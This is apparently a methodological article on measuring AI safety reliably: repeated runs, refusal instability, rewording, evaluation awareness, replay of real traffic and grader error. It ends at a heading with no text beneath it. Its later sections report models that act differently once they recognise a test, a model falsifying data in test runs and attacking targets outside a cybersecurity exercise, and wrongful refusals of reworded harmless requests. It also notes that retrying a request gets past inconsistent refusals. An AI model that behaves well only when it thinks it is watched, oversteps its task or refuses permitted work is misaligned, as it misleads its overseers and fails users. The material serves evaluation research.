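Suppose an evaluator runs five harmful prompts ten times each, counting a run as a failure if the model fully complies and as a success otherwise.

| Prompt | Refuse | Partial | Comply | Failure rate | SSI | Label changes? | pass^5 |
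|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.0 | No | 1.00 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.9 | Yes | 0.50 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Yes | 1.00 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 0.5 | Yes | 0.004 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 1.0 | No | 0.00 |
| All five | | | | 32% | 0.80 | 60% | 0.50 |

Prompt E gets a harmful answer every time and has the same perfect SSI as prompt A. Prompt C adds to the flip rate although it never produced a failure by the evaluator's definition.

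The overall pass^5 is the average of the pass^5 values for the separate prompts. Putting the average success rate into the formula instead gives 0.68^5, or 0.15, when the true average is 0.50. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that this shortcut never overestimates the true value and underestimates it whenever success rates differ between tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs of 507 business tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of its attempts. The shortcut would give a pass^20 of about 0.002%, but the actual figure was 47%, because the model succeeds almost every time on many tasks and rarely on others.

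The estimates are also noisy when n is close to k. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The formula puts its pass^8 at 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%. The formula is correct on average, but with ten runs of a single task it gives 2.2% after eight successes, 20% after nine and 100% after ten. An evaluator therefore needs many more than ten runs to estimate pass^8 for one prompt.

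### Which measure suits which claim

The forms of safety claim described earlier need different measures.

| Claim | Measure |
|---|---|
| The model cannot do X | pass@k, where a success is a completed harmful task |
| The model will not do X | pass^k, where a success is a run without a failure |
| The system fails less often than r overall | Average failure rate, weighted by how often users send each prompt |
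| No prompt fails more often than r | Highest failure rate of any prompt |

The choice of metric can change which model looks best. On the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 94%, but a pass^20 of only 18%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 48%. If the tasks had been cyberattacks, an evaluator worried about what an attacker could eventually achieve would look at Kimi-K3's pass@20, while someone using an agent to process invoices would care far more about its pass^20.

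The highest failure rate on any single prompt deserves more attention than it usually gets. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o mini repeatedly on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The model refused most of them more than 95% of the time. But the researchers estimated a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. Anyone who sends such a prompt will almost certainly get a harmful answer.

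The prompt that fails most often in a test does so partly by chance. If 100 prompts all fail 5% of the time and the evaluator runs each one ten times, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will fail three or more times and so appear to have a failure rate of at least 30%. The evaluator should run the worst prompts again and estimate their failure rates from the new runs alone.

The table of claims leaves out the flip rate and the SSI because neither depends on which behaviour the model repeats. They help determine whether one run per prompt would have been enough.

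### How often refusals change

Larsen's study (latest version October 2026) applies these measures to refusals. Larsen took 876 plainly worded harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and sent them to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

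| Model | Responses that refused | Flip rate | Mean SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 0.965 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 0.944 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 0.938 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 0.938 |

Between 18% and 28% of the requests changed label at least once, depending on the model. The model that refused most often, Qwen 3 8B, also had the highest flip rate, and the model that refused least often had the lowest. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that ranking models by stability can reverse their ranking by refusal rate.

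Larsen then checked how well one run represents several. For Llama 3.1 8B, this time with Llama 3.1 70B as grader, the label from a single run matched the most common label of five runs for 98.7% of requests at temperature zero. Agreement fell to 95.1% at temperature 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0.

Those figures are probably too reassuring for a safety claim. The single run was one of the five, so it was partly compared with itself. More importantly, a majority label is the wrong standard for a "will not" claim. If most runs of a request refused, majority labelling counts a single run that gave a harmful answer as a mistake, even though that run disproves the claim.

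Flip rates need at least as much care, because they rise with the number of runs. As with model B in the first section, a label that is unlikely on any single run will still appear on most prompts if there are enough runs. Saying that a quarter of prompts flip therefore means little without the number of runs, and flip rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number. Larsen's 20 runs also span four temperatures, and hardly any product uses all four. With five runs at temperature 1.0 alone, the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 23.6%.

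The SSI tends to be too high when the evaluator uses only a few runs, though it levels off as runs are added. A request that the model refuses half the time has an expected SSI of 0.69 over 5 runs and 0.59 over 20.

Some of the flips are between a refusal and a partial answer, which many safety tests would not count as a change. The average flip rate over the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, and to 17.8% when Larsen counted them as full compliance. The rate of flips between safe and unsafe answers therefore depends on whether a partial answer counts as safe. A few of the flips come from the grader, which sometimes gave different labels to identical texts.

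Instability also varied widely by topic. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that the 112 copyright requests, such as those for passages from protected books, had a mean SSI of 0.57, and 89% of them were unstable. The 15 self-harm requests had a mean of 0.99, and none was unstable. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but may leave it unclear whether reproducing protected text counts as harm. The exact shares are doubtful, because the copyright, hacking and misinformation categories alone imply about 132 unstable requests, while the highest overall figure Larsen gives for any model implies about 125. The contrast between copyright and self-harm is too large for this to matter much. The overall flip rate is probably too pessimistic for a claim about weapons or self-harm, so an evaluator should calculate the rate for that specific topic.

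Someone who can retry a request can exploit this instability. Across the four models, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request produced full compliance at least once in 20 runs. For those combinations, the median expected number of attempts an attacker would need was two. That median excludes the other 87% of combinations, in which the model never fully complied, so it does not apply to harmful requests in general.

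### A hundred runs of each prompt

Broadwater's study uses fewer prompts and many more runs. The method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, takes its name from electronics, where engineers apply heat, voltage or vibration to expose faults sooner than ordinary use would. Broadwater instead repeats each prompt many times and raises the models' temperature settings. The main comparison covered GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts, with 100 runs of each prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

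At temperature zero this gave 9,000 outputs per model, enough to estimate failure rates on these prompts quite precisely. But as described in the first section, Gemma's failure rate was still anywhere from about 2.5 to 11 times that of GPT-OSS, depending on whether failures to refuse and gibberish were counted along with harmful outputs.

Broadwater argues that shallow testing hides such differences. Gemma and GPT-OSS scored nearly the same with three runs per prompt (0.978 and 0.989), but with 100 runs their failure rates on the widest definition were 19.5% and 7.8%. These figures are not fully comparable, because an answer that merely fails to refuse gets half marks in the three-run score but counts as a full failure in the failure rate. Scoring the 100-run labels the same way as the three-run test gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS.

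Those scores are still well below 0.978 and 0.989, and the number of runs can't explain the gap. Extra runs make an average more precise but don't systematically raise or lower it, and chance is unlikely to produce a gap this large in the 270 outputs of the shallow test. Something else probably differed between the two tests. The 100 runs give better estimates for each prompt, but they don't show that three runs inflate a model's score. Broadwater also found fewer prompts with no failures in the longer test, which would happen with any model that fails occasionally.

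Temperature had little effect on most models' failure rates. In a preliminary test with Gemma, the rate rose from 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at 1.0. In the main comparison, the rates of three models barely changed between 0 and 0.8, while GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to 3%. Most of GPT-OSS's failures at temperature zero were gibberish. A model that always takes the most likely token can get stuck repeating itself, so some randomness may have helped, though Broadwater did not test this explanation. The choice of prompts made a much bigger difference than temperature. At temperature zero, Gemma failed 5.5% of the time on the preliminary set and 19.5% on the main one.

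### Larger and newer models

Nearly all of these results come from small models, and larger ones may well be more consistent. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine answers agreed. Models with 2 to 8 billion parameters were typically consistent on 50–85% of questions. Three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters reached 96–99% at their best temperatures, although one, Qwen 2.5 72B, dropped to 87% at temperature 1.0. Answering multiple-choice questions is a different task from deciding whether to refuse a request, but the size of the gap between small and larger models is a reason not to apply Larsen's percentages to a large commercial model.

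Commercial models still vary in how they respond to sensitive requests. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout in March 2026. Each model received each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times through its consumer app and 100 times through the programming interface that developers use. A grader recorded whether each of the 30,000 responses answered the question directly.

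That makes 300 combinations of question, model and route. In 222 of them, the model did the same thing all 100 times. In the other 78, it sometimes answered directly and sometimes didn't, so the flip rate over 100 runs was 26%. When asked through the programming interface whether suicide might be justified, GPT-5.3 answered directly in 43 of 100 runs, Gemini in 71 and Llama in none. The grader agreed with human raters on 96% of a sample, so grading errors could account for combinations with only one or two unusual labels. They are much less likely to explain the 48 combinations in which between 5 and 95 of the responses were direct.

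In this study, a direct answer is sometimes the right response. For example, directing someone who reports suicidal thoughts to a crisis line counts as a direct answer. The figures therefore measure how consistently the models behaved, and only the answers to the most dangerous questions provide much evidence about safety.

For the most capable models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, no published study seems to repeat individual harmful requests many times and report how much the results vary for each one. The developers may have such results. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) includes three runs of GPT-6-Luna on harmful scientific requests, but it reports only averages of 46.0% for explicit refusals and 2.7% for harmful successes. Those averages don't show whether the model refused the same requests each time.

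Some evidence suggests that recent models also refuse inconsistently. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), GPT-5.1 Chat refused to rate a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science in 6 of 20 runs, and in 3 of 20 when the researchers tried again later. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a safety filter blocked Claude Opus 5.5 from answering one harmless decision task in 89% of calls when a gamble was listed first and in 1% when it was listed second. This is an effect of option order rather than repetition, but it suggests that repeated runs of only one version would have been misleading.

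### Choosing the number of runs

Published advice on the number of runs per prompt (k) varies widely because the studies were estimating different things. Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, and five or more at higher ones, which is enough to recover the most common label in most cases. Those numbers are much too small to support a claim that no prompt fails more often than some rate. Three runs of a prompt that fails 10% of the time will miss the problem in 73% of tests (0.9^3). Broadwater found that estimates changed little after 20 to 50 runs, but at failure rates of several per cent. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, 50 runs will still miss the problem in about 60% of tests.

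An evaluator can choose the number of runs based on the highest failure rate that the claim allows for a single prompt. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure on a prompt that fails at rate q, the evaluator needs about 3/q runs. The exact numbers are 29 runs for a rate of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. If the claim is only about the average over many prompts, a few runs of each are usually enough.

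Not every prompt needs the same number of runs. If the first three answers to a multiple-choice question are all different, the model can no longer meet a nine-out-of-ten rule like that of Pinhanez and colleagues, so the tester can stop. Kher and colleagues developed a more general way to allocate runs. After every run, they update their estimate of the prompt's refusal rate and the uncertainty around it. They then run the prompt for which one more answer should most help determine whether the refusal rate is above a chosen threshold.

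On the JailbreakBench prompts, this method saved 54–84% of the runs at thresholds up to 0.8, but no notable share at 0.95. If the evaluator starts out treating every refusal rate as equally likely, 13 refusals in a row are enough to be 95% sure that a prompt's rate is above 0.8, but it takes 58 to be as sure that the rate is above 0.95. At the higher threshold, almost every prompt still needs more runs, so few runs can be moved from one prompt to another. Safety claims tend to need high thresholds, which limits how many runs this kind of method can save.

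The UK AI Security Institute has a similar tool. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports that the tool cut 57–97% of the planned runs from an evaluation of 200 items with ten runs each, without changing the overall conclusions. The tool samples more cautiously as measured performance approaches zero, because a rare success at a dangerous task may be the most important result of the test.

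Extra runs on borderline prompts can bias the average, and it is easy to misjudge the direction. Suppose every prompt in a set fails 5% of the time. After ten runs each, about 60% of the prompts have shown no failures, so the evaluator stops testing them and estimates their failure rate as zero. The other 40% get 40 more runs, which pull their estimates down from 10% or more towards the true 5%. The average over all the prompts is then about 2.6%, roughly half the true rate. The simplest remedy is to calculate the average from the first ten runs only and use the extra runs only for statements about particular prompts.

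The bank from the earlier sections could apply this to its 200 requests for other people's account details. It runs each request ten times at production settings and calculates its average failure rate from these 2,000 runs. Say 12 requests produce a leak or a partial leak at least once. The bank runs those 12 another 50 times each, and does the same for 20 requests chosen at random from the 188 that produced no leaks. It includes the random 20 because a request that leaks 2% of the time has an 82% chance of not leaking in ten runs. The whole test takes 3,600 runs, compared with 12,000 if every request were run 60 times. If several of the random 20 leak in the extra runs, ten runs were too few to separate safe requests from unsafe ones, and the bank should run all 200 requests more times.

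## Changing the wording and checking that test behaviour carries over to use

Sixty runs of one prompt show only how a model responds to that exact text. The bank's customers will ask for other people's account details in many other ways, perhaps with typing errors, in Polish, or at the end of a long complaint about a card fee. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, points out that an evaluator has to change the wording, the order of options or the conversation history to find out whether a result holds across such differences.

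The method comes from capability testing. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that subtle changes in prompt format could change the accuracy of Llama-2-13B, a small open-weight model, by up to 76 percentage points. In 2024 Mizrahi and colleagues argued for scoring models over many prompts instead of one. *EvalSafetyGap* treats these results as a reason to check safety tests for the same weakness, which researchers have since begun to do.

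### Building a set of variants

A variant changes something about the input but leaves the request alone. For the bank's assistant, the set might look like this:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "What's the balance on my sister's account?" becomes "How much money does my sister have with you?" |
| Typing | Misspellings, missing capitals, extra spaces |
| Format | The same request as a bullet point or as a field in a form |
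| Language | Polish, or a mixture of Polish and English |
| Position in the conversation | The request follows ten ordinary messages about a lost card |
| Surrounding documents | The customer pastes in a long letter and asks at the end |
| Available tools | The account-search tool is switched on or off |

The last row is needed even if the request doesn't mention a tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in how models refuse harmful requests appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it.

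The evaluator should not ask the model under test to rephrase harmful requests, because it may refuse or water them down. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) prepared all their variants in advance and sent the same text to every model. They made most of the variants with machine translation, which doesn't refuse. To paraphrase a request, they translated it into a language very different from English, such as Japanese or Finnish, and then back. They kept a paraphrase if its similarity to the original was between 0.30 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a higher score meant the wording had hardly changed and a lower score meant the meaning might have changed.

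Paraphrases written by a language model may be too tidy to test sensitivity to wording well. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied several kinds of change to standard capability tests. The worst change to spelling or spacing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, while the worst paraphrase by GPT-4o lowered it by only 0.4. The researchers suggest that a model's paraphrases may standardise the language and so make questions easier. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, since paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points.

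The bank's logs are probably the best source of variants for a claim about ordinary customers, because they contain wordings that no evaluator would think of. The bank can also count how often each wording occurs, which it needs to know to calculate an average failure rate.

### Checking that a variant still makes the same request

"What's the balance on our joint account?" is worded much like the question about the sister's account, but a joint holder is entitled to the answer. An assistant that refuses to give the sister's balance but gives the joint balance is therefore not being inconsistent. Automatic measures of text similarity will miss this difference.

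The check is fairly easy for capability tests because every question has a correct answer. Romanou and colleagues accepted a variant if it kept the same correct answer and all the information needed to reach it. A model checked samples of every kind of variant, and three experts also checked the kinds most likely to cause problems. In 99.8% of cases, the question had kept all its crucial information.

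Harmful requests have no answer key, so an evaluator can write down what a complying answer would have to contain, then ask reviewers whether the same answer would satisfy both the original request and the reworded one. The reviewers should decide before they see any of the model's outputs, or they may be tempted to discard the variants that produced awkward results.

Zhou and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check whether each variant kept the intent of the original request. It judged that 92–94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions did, but only 82% of the requests that another model had reframed as indirect or hypothetical questions. Some of those had become abstract questions, which partly explains why they drew few harmful answers. When the researchers excluded every variant that Claude judged to have lost the original intent, the share of requests on which Gemini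 2.5 Pro failed at least once fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%. Claude also graded the answers, so if it misunderstood a request, both the intent check and the grading could have been affected.

### Three measures and a worked example

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 100 harmful requests in their original wording, and the model refuses 98. The evaluator then sends five paraphrases of each request, one time each.

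| Version | Requests that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 98% |
| Paraphrase 1 | 3 | 97% |
| Paraphrase 2 | 4 | 96% |
| Paraphrase 3 | 4 | 96% |
| Paraphrase 4 | 5 | 95% |
| Paraphrase 5 | 6 | 94% |
| At least one of the five paraphrases | 15 | 85% |

The paraphrases mostly fail on different requests, and 15 of the 100 requests fail under at least one of them. Ten of the 15 fail under one paraphrase, three under two and two under three, which accounts for all 22 failures in the table. Two summary figures look reassuring because they don't show how many requests are affected. The best and worst versions differ by 4 points, and the ratio of the average paraphrased score to the original score is 95.6/98, or about 0.98.

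A "will not" claim depends on the 15. The spread matters more to someone comparing models, because a 4-point difference between wordings can easily be larger than the difference between two products. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, a single kind of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

The 15 failures do not yet prove that wording matters. The paraphrases failed in 22 of 500 runs, or 4.4%. If every request failed 4.4% of the time whatever its wording, about 20 of the 100 requests would be expected to fail at least once in five runs (100 × (1 − 0.956^5)), which is more than 15. The evaluator therefore needs to run the original wording of each request five times at the same settings as a control. If only three requests ever fail in the control, most of the 15 failures probably depend on the wording. If 14 do, the failures found with the paraphrases are mostly random variation.

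The number of failing requests grows with the number of variants, just as the flip rate grows with the number of runs. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that evaluators report at least the number of variants, the exact template, the sampling settings and the rule for combining the results.

### What rewording does to safety results

Zhou and colleagues included the control. They sent 370 harmful requests from public test sets to five models at temperature zero. Each model received every request in its original English and as a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question. They counted an answer as unsafe if it gave practical help with the request.

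| Model | Unsafe on the original | Unsafe on the worst single form | Unsafe on at least one of five forms | Safe on the original, unsafe on another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

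The most dangerous form differed between models. Of the 20 comparisons between a new form and the original, six showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those the new form was safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe answers on every new form than on the original, yet it also had the most requests that it answered safely in the original form but unsafely in another. Comparing only the average for each form would suggest that rewording made this model safer.

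For the control, the researchers ran the original wording five times on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Almost all of DeepSeek's repeated answers differed in their text, but no safety label changed for either model. So for these two models, the new failures come from the wording, at least at temperature zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the most striking result, was not in the control. Larsen's labels changed between runs at temperature zero, so Gemini's might too.

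On average, testing one form of each request caught 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five forms, and testing three caught 85%. This hints at diminishing returns, but a sixth form might have revealed failures that all five missed. Three of the four new forms also used the same Chinese translation software, so the set is less varied than it looks.

Rewording affected harmless requests too. In a set of 250 requests that a model should answer, the five models answered the original but refused at least one reworded version in 6–18% of cases. The instability therefore reduces helpfulness as well as safety, and a developer who responds by making the model refuse more may cause more wrongful refusals.

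Other experiments found smaller effects. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that changing a single word can make small open-weight models refuse harmful requests less often, but the harmfulness of their answers rose by at most 0.04 on the grader's scale. Counting only refusals would have exaggerated the problem. *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests whether models put operational goals ahead of safety, paraphrased those goals for four models and found that scores changed by at most 5. This is good evidence that its overall scores are stable, but weaker evidence that results on individual scenarios are, because opposite changes may cancel out in the total.

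Changes of wording still affect newer models, judging by the capability tests on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But the safety results above come from models at least a generation old, so their percentages may not apply to current ones.

### Why more runs cannot reveal a model that recognises tests

Differences in wording are at least partly due to chance, so a larger and more varied sample of prompts helps. Such a sample does not help if a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested, since every prompt may contain features that reveal the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

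Let r be the share of conversations in which the model recognises a test. The failure rate that an evaluator measures is then

r × (failure rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (failure rate when it does not)

Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of conversations that it recognises as tests and in 2% of all others. If it recognises 99% of the test conversations, the evaluator measures a failure rate of about 0.12%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use is about 1.9%, roughly 16 times the measured rate. Running the same test a million more times would give a very precise estimate of 0.12%. Testing five paraphrases of every prompt would probably give the same figure, unless some of them looked more like real use.

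A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The model may act recklessly because its reasoning treats the setting as a simulation in which nothing has consequences.

### How well models recognise tests

Models can tell most tests from real use when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each was a test. It classified 98.9–100% of the records from six groups of existing evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The giveaways were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

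*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a similar task, with 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. Each model's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. A poor choice of wording for the question could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. All the models rated real conversations written by Claude as less test-like than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so the result also depends on which model wrote the conversations.

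Recognising a test when asked, noticing one during a task and acting on that awareness are three different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the evaluators measured.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, usually give the share of runs in which a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. That share can rise sharply during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and the outside evaluator Apollo Research reported an increase from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite work on OpenAI's o3 in which reasoning about oversight emerged from training on capabilities alone,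 so such reasoning may appear even if developers don't train a model to do well on safety tests.

The reports from 2026 mostly describe further increases in how often models mention being evaluated. Anthropic found significantly more of these mentions in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo in which Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest.

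In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about 200 times lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It concluded that, with Astra's awareness of being tested so high, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, and another 10,000 runs of the same test would not have changed that conclusion.

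### Whether awareness changes behaviour

There is a fair amount of evidence that models commonly recognise a test and still behave as they would anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues of the compliance gap, which is how much more often a model complies with requests in one setting than in another when it has cues about whether anyone is observing it. The gap exceeded 1% in only five of 25 models. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning a test in the reasoning had limited effect on what models did next. In Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic saw some concerning hints of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading, but they appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour.

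The main evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that suppress that awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic did this by adjusting Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity, the model in some cases became more likely to take harmful actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. Bharadwaj summarises work by the research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

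These findings are compatible if awareness has little effect on most behaviour but a large effect on a few kinds, which seems the most likely explanation. How much the effect matters depends on the safety claim. A gap of half a percentage point would fall below the 1% threshold in the study of 25 models, but it is 500 times the failure rate the bank will tolerate.

### More realistic tests

Adding detail may not be enough to make tests harder to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open-weight models, found that models' awareness of being tested depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario is. An office simulation with convincing emails and calendars may still be recognisable as a test if it leaves a secret password in plain view and gives the model a reason to steal it.

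Real incidents are a good source of plausible tasks. After an internal model misbehaved during long tasks, OpenAI built tests from the failures it had observed and found that improving the model's performance on these tests also made the model safer in use. Such tests cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar test on Astra, simulating difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. The institute doesn't yet know how far this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly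 spotted a simulation, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of real-world danger.

### Replaying real conversations

Another approach is to take the tests from real use. Williams and colleagues take de-identified conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader labels it. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast of that failure's rate after release. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

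For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Where a rate changed by at least half between models, the method usually predicted the direction. On the kinds of prohibited content where a comparison was possible, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But across all 20 kinds, it was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

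The worst forecast was for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

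Tools make replay harder because a new model may request files or web pages that were not used in the original conversation. OpenAI uses a second model to simulate the tools' replies. When this second model had access to the original conversation, the code and past replies, a judge comparing real and simulated coding sessions picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

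Astra seems to have recognised tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In replays of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives less weight to the comparison with the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. Astra's actions drew 53% fewer serious warnings than Sol's, and 57% fewer on the tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested. That suggests the improvement doesn't depend on awareness of being tested. However, this comparison only accounts for awareness that appears in the written reasoning, and the same report finds that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's did.

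Replay also covers only what users were already doing. OpenAI still prefers traditional tests for severe but uncommon risks. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. Outside researchers cannot access the private logs. The team's forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 when it used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data.

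### Comparing tests with use, and looking inside the model

A developer with access to real traffic can compare how often the model's reasoning mentions a test during testing and in deployment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds similar rates for a new language model in safety tests and in deployment, except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. A higher rate in a test is a useful warning that the scenario looks contrived. But the report cautions that a model whose reasoning never mentions a test may still have recognised one. For example, Li and colleagues report that models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, yet don't clearly behave as if they were unaware of them.

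Researchers can look for test awareness that never appears in a model's text by examining the numbers the model computes internally. They run the model on prompts from tests and from real use, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to use those numbers to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on six open-weight models all achieved an AUROC above 0.7. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, internal readings suggested unstated awareness that it might be in a test in about 29% of the main behavioural tests.

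A probe may detect something simpler, such as exam-style formatting, and even a good one doesn't show that recognising a test affects behaviour. Researchers can test this by weakening the internal signal while the model works, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on those results, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn mentions that one of the signals represented fake or suspicious content. Weakening it made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. However, a model that is worse at noticing suspicious content might misbehave for that reason alone, so the experiment may overstate the effect of test awareness.

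To check such methods, researchers need cases where they know whether the model recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes models trained to leave a harmless marker in their answers when they recognise a test. An earlier model of this kind adds type hints, which are optional labels, to its Python code during tests but not in real use. Researchers can then compare a probe's results with the marker to see whether the probe detects that the model recognised a test. A method that works on a model trained this way might still fail on one that learned to recognise tests by itself.

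The bank rents its model and can't look inside it, but it can compare how the model behaves in different settings. It could insert its 200 requests for other people's account details at natural points in replayed customer conversations, and also send the same requests alone. If the assistant leaks details in 0.5% of runs when the request stands alone and in 3% when it follows a real conversation, the difference might come from the longer context or from the model recognising the bare requests as a test. Either way, the bank can't base its release claim on the 0.5% figure.

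## Checking the grader and the scoring rule

The bank's leak rates are calculated from the grader's labels, so they also depend on the grader. If a request gets a different label on a second run, the model may have written something different, the grader may have judged the same text differently, or the definition of a leak may be too vague to settle the case.

Running the model more times can't separate these causes, and an erratic grader can make a consistent model look unstable. Suppose a model refuses every request and the grader wrongly flags a random 2% of the refusals. Over 20 runs, about a third of the prompts will change label at least once (1 − 0.98^20). That is a higher flip rate than Larsen found for any of the four models in the study of repeated refusals.

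### Grading the same output again

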